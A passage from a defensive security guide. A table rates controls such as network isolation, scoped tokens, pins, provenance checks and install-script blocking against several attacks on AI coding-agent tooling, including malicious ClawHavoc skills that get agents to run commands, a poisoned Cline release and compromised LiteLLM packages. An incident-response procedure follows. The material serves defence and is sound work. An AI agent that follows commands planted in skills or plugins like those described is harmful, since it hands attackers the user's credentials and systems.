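| Control | Open OpenClaw panels | LiteLLM gateway flaws | Cline 2.3.0 | ClawHavoc skills | Plugin4Shell | LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
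|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback or private network | Would have stopped: strangers could not connect | Would have limited: insiders could still attack | No effect: the user's machine fetched the update | No effect: the user fetched the skill | No effect: the agent fetched the plugin | Would have stopped: the leaked key alone could not reach the platform |
| Gateway login that works behind a proxy | Would have stopped: visitors needed a password | Would have limited: it closed gateways with default keys, but some flaws bypassed the login | No effect: no gateway was involved | No effect: no gateway was involved | No effect: no gateway was involved | No effect: the intruder had a valid key |
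| Separate identity and narrow scopes | Would have limited: the agent held less access | Would have limited: each provider key allowed less | Would have stopped: a token for a separate nightly package could not publish this one | Would have limited: the agent's own tokens allowed less | Would have limited: the agent's own tokens allowed less | Would have limited: the intruder could propose changes but not override the release rules |
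| Expiry and tested revocation | Would have limited: copied keys stopped working sooner | Would have limited: copied keys stopped working sooner | Would have stopped: a test would have exposed the working token | Would have limited: stolen tokens stopped working sooner | Would have limited: stolen tokens stopped working sooner | Would have stopped: the master key was useless by October |
| Isolated host | Would have limited: other files were safe, the agent's tokens were not | Would have limited: other systems were safer, stored keys were not | Would have limited: OpenClaw stayed inside the isolated environment | Would have limited: it helped only if the agent ran the command | Would have limited: the plugin could not read the developer's other files | Would have limited: the stealer got only the secrets inside |
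| Approved and reviewed sources | No effect: no plugin was involved | No effect: no plugin was involved | No effect: Cline was a normal, trusted source | Would have stopped: a reviewer could reject the false prerequisite | Would have limited: company copies blocked it, links did not | No effect: the official registries carried it |
| Pins checked after download | No effect: the settings were at fault | No effect: a pin could even hold back the fix | Would have stopped: users kept the earlier version | No effect: the skills were malicious from the start | Would have stopped: the agent detected the wrong commit | Would have stopped: users kept the earlier version |
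| Install scripts turned off | No effect: the attack installed no package | No effect: the attack installed no package | Would have stopped: the script installed OpenClaw | No effect: the command was in the skill's instructions | No effect: the plugin could run code later | No effect: Python ran the malware at start-up |
| Publishing without stored tokens | No effect: the attacker published nothing | No effect: the attacker published nothing | Would have stopped: there was no token to steal | No effect: the attackers used their own accounts | No effect: the attacker controlled the repository | No effect: the official workflow published it |
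| Provenance check | No effect: the attacker published nothing | No effect: the attacker published nothing | Would have stopped: the attestation was missing | No effect: it could not show the publisher's intent | No effect: the attacker controlled the source | No effect: the signature was valid |
| Two-day delay | No effect: the attack needed no update | No effect: it could even hold back the fix | Would have stopped: a clean version came within eight hours | Would have limited: some skills stayed up longer | No effect: the agent reported an older, approved commit | Would have stopped: all copies were gone within three hours |

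### The order of response after an exposure

The first step is to isolate the affected machine so that malware on it can't send out more credentials or receive new commands. Disconnecting it from the network is usually better than switching it off, which erases its memory. If only a key has leaked, the first step is to block access to the interface that accepts it. A publisher should also stop further releases and withdraw the bad one. At least one person with access to each registry should always be on call, since LiteLLM's response in October was delayed by almost an hour while people with access were woken.

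Responders should preserve evidence before they clean anything. They need a copy of the disk, the agent's session logs, the list of running programs, and the audit logs of every service the agent could use. They should export the audit logs early, because services delete old entries and intruders may delete records, as one did at LiteLLM. The copies may contain working credentials, so they need protection. Responders can use this evidence to list which credentials were accessible.

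Next they remove anything that would let the attacker return. This includes background services, altered agent settings, unfamiliar MCP servers and skills, and any device or user account the attacker added. Uninstalling the bad package may not be enough. For example, removing Cline left OpenClaw in place, and running pip too early would have restarted the LiteLLM malware. If the attacker could run arbitrary code, rebuilding the machine is safer than cleaning it.

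They then revoke the old credentials and issue new ones from a clean machine, since malware on the affected one could copy the replacements. If a thief may already be using a credential, a colleague should revoke it from another computer immediately, without waiting for the first steps to finish. The replacement still has to wait until the affected machine is clean.

Responders should first replace credentials that can create others, such as an organisation owner's token or a gateway's master key. They should quickly move on to cloud logins and model provider keys, because the October attacker tested stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Responders must also revoke any keys the intruder created, since these may still work after the master key is replaced.

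Finally, they try each old credential from a clean machine and record that the service refused it. They should repeat the test later, because some services keep accepting a revoked token for a short time. If an old credential still works in the later test, somebody has probably revoked the wrong one, as Cline's staff did, and the intruder may still have access.
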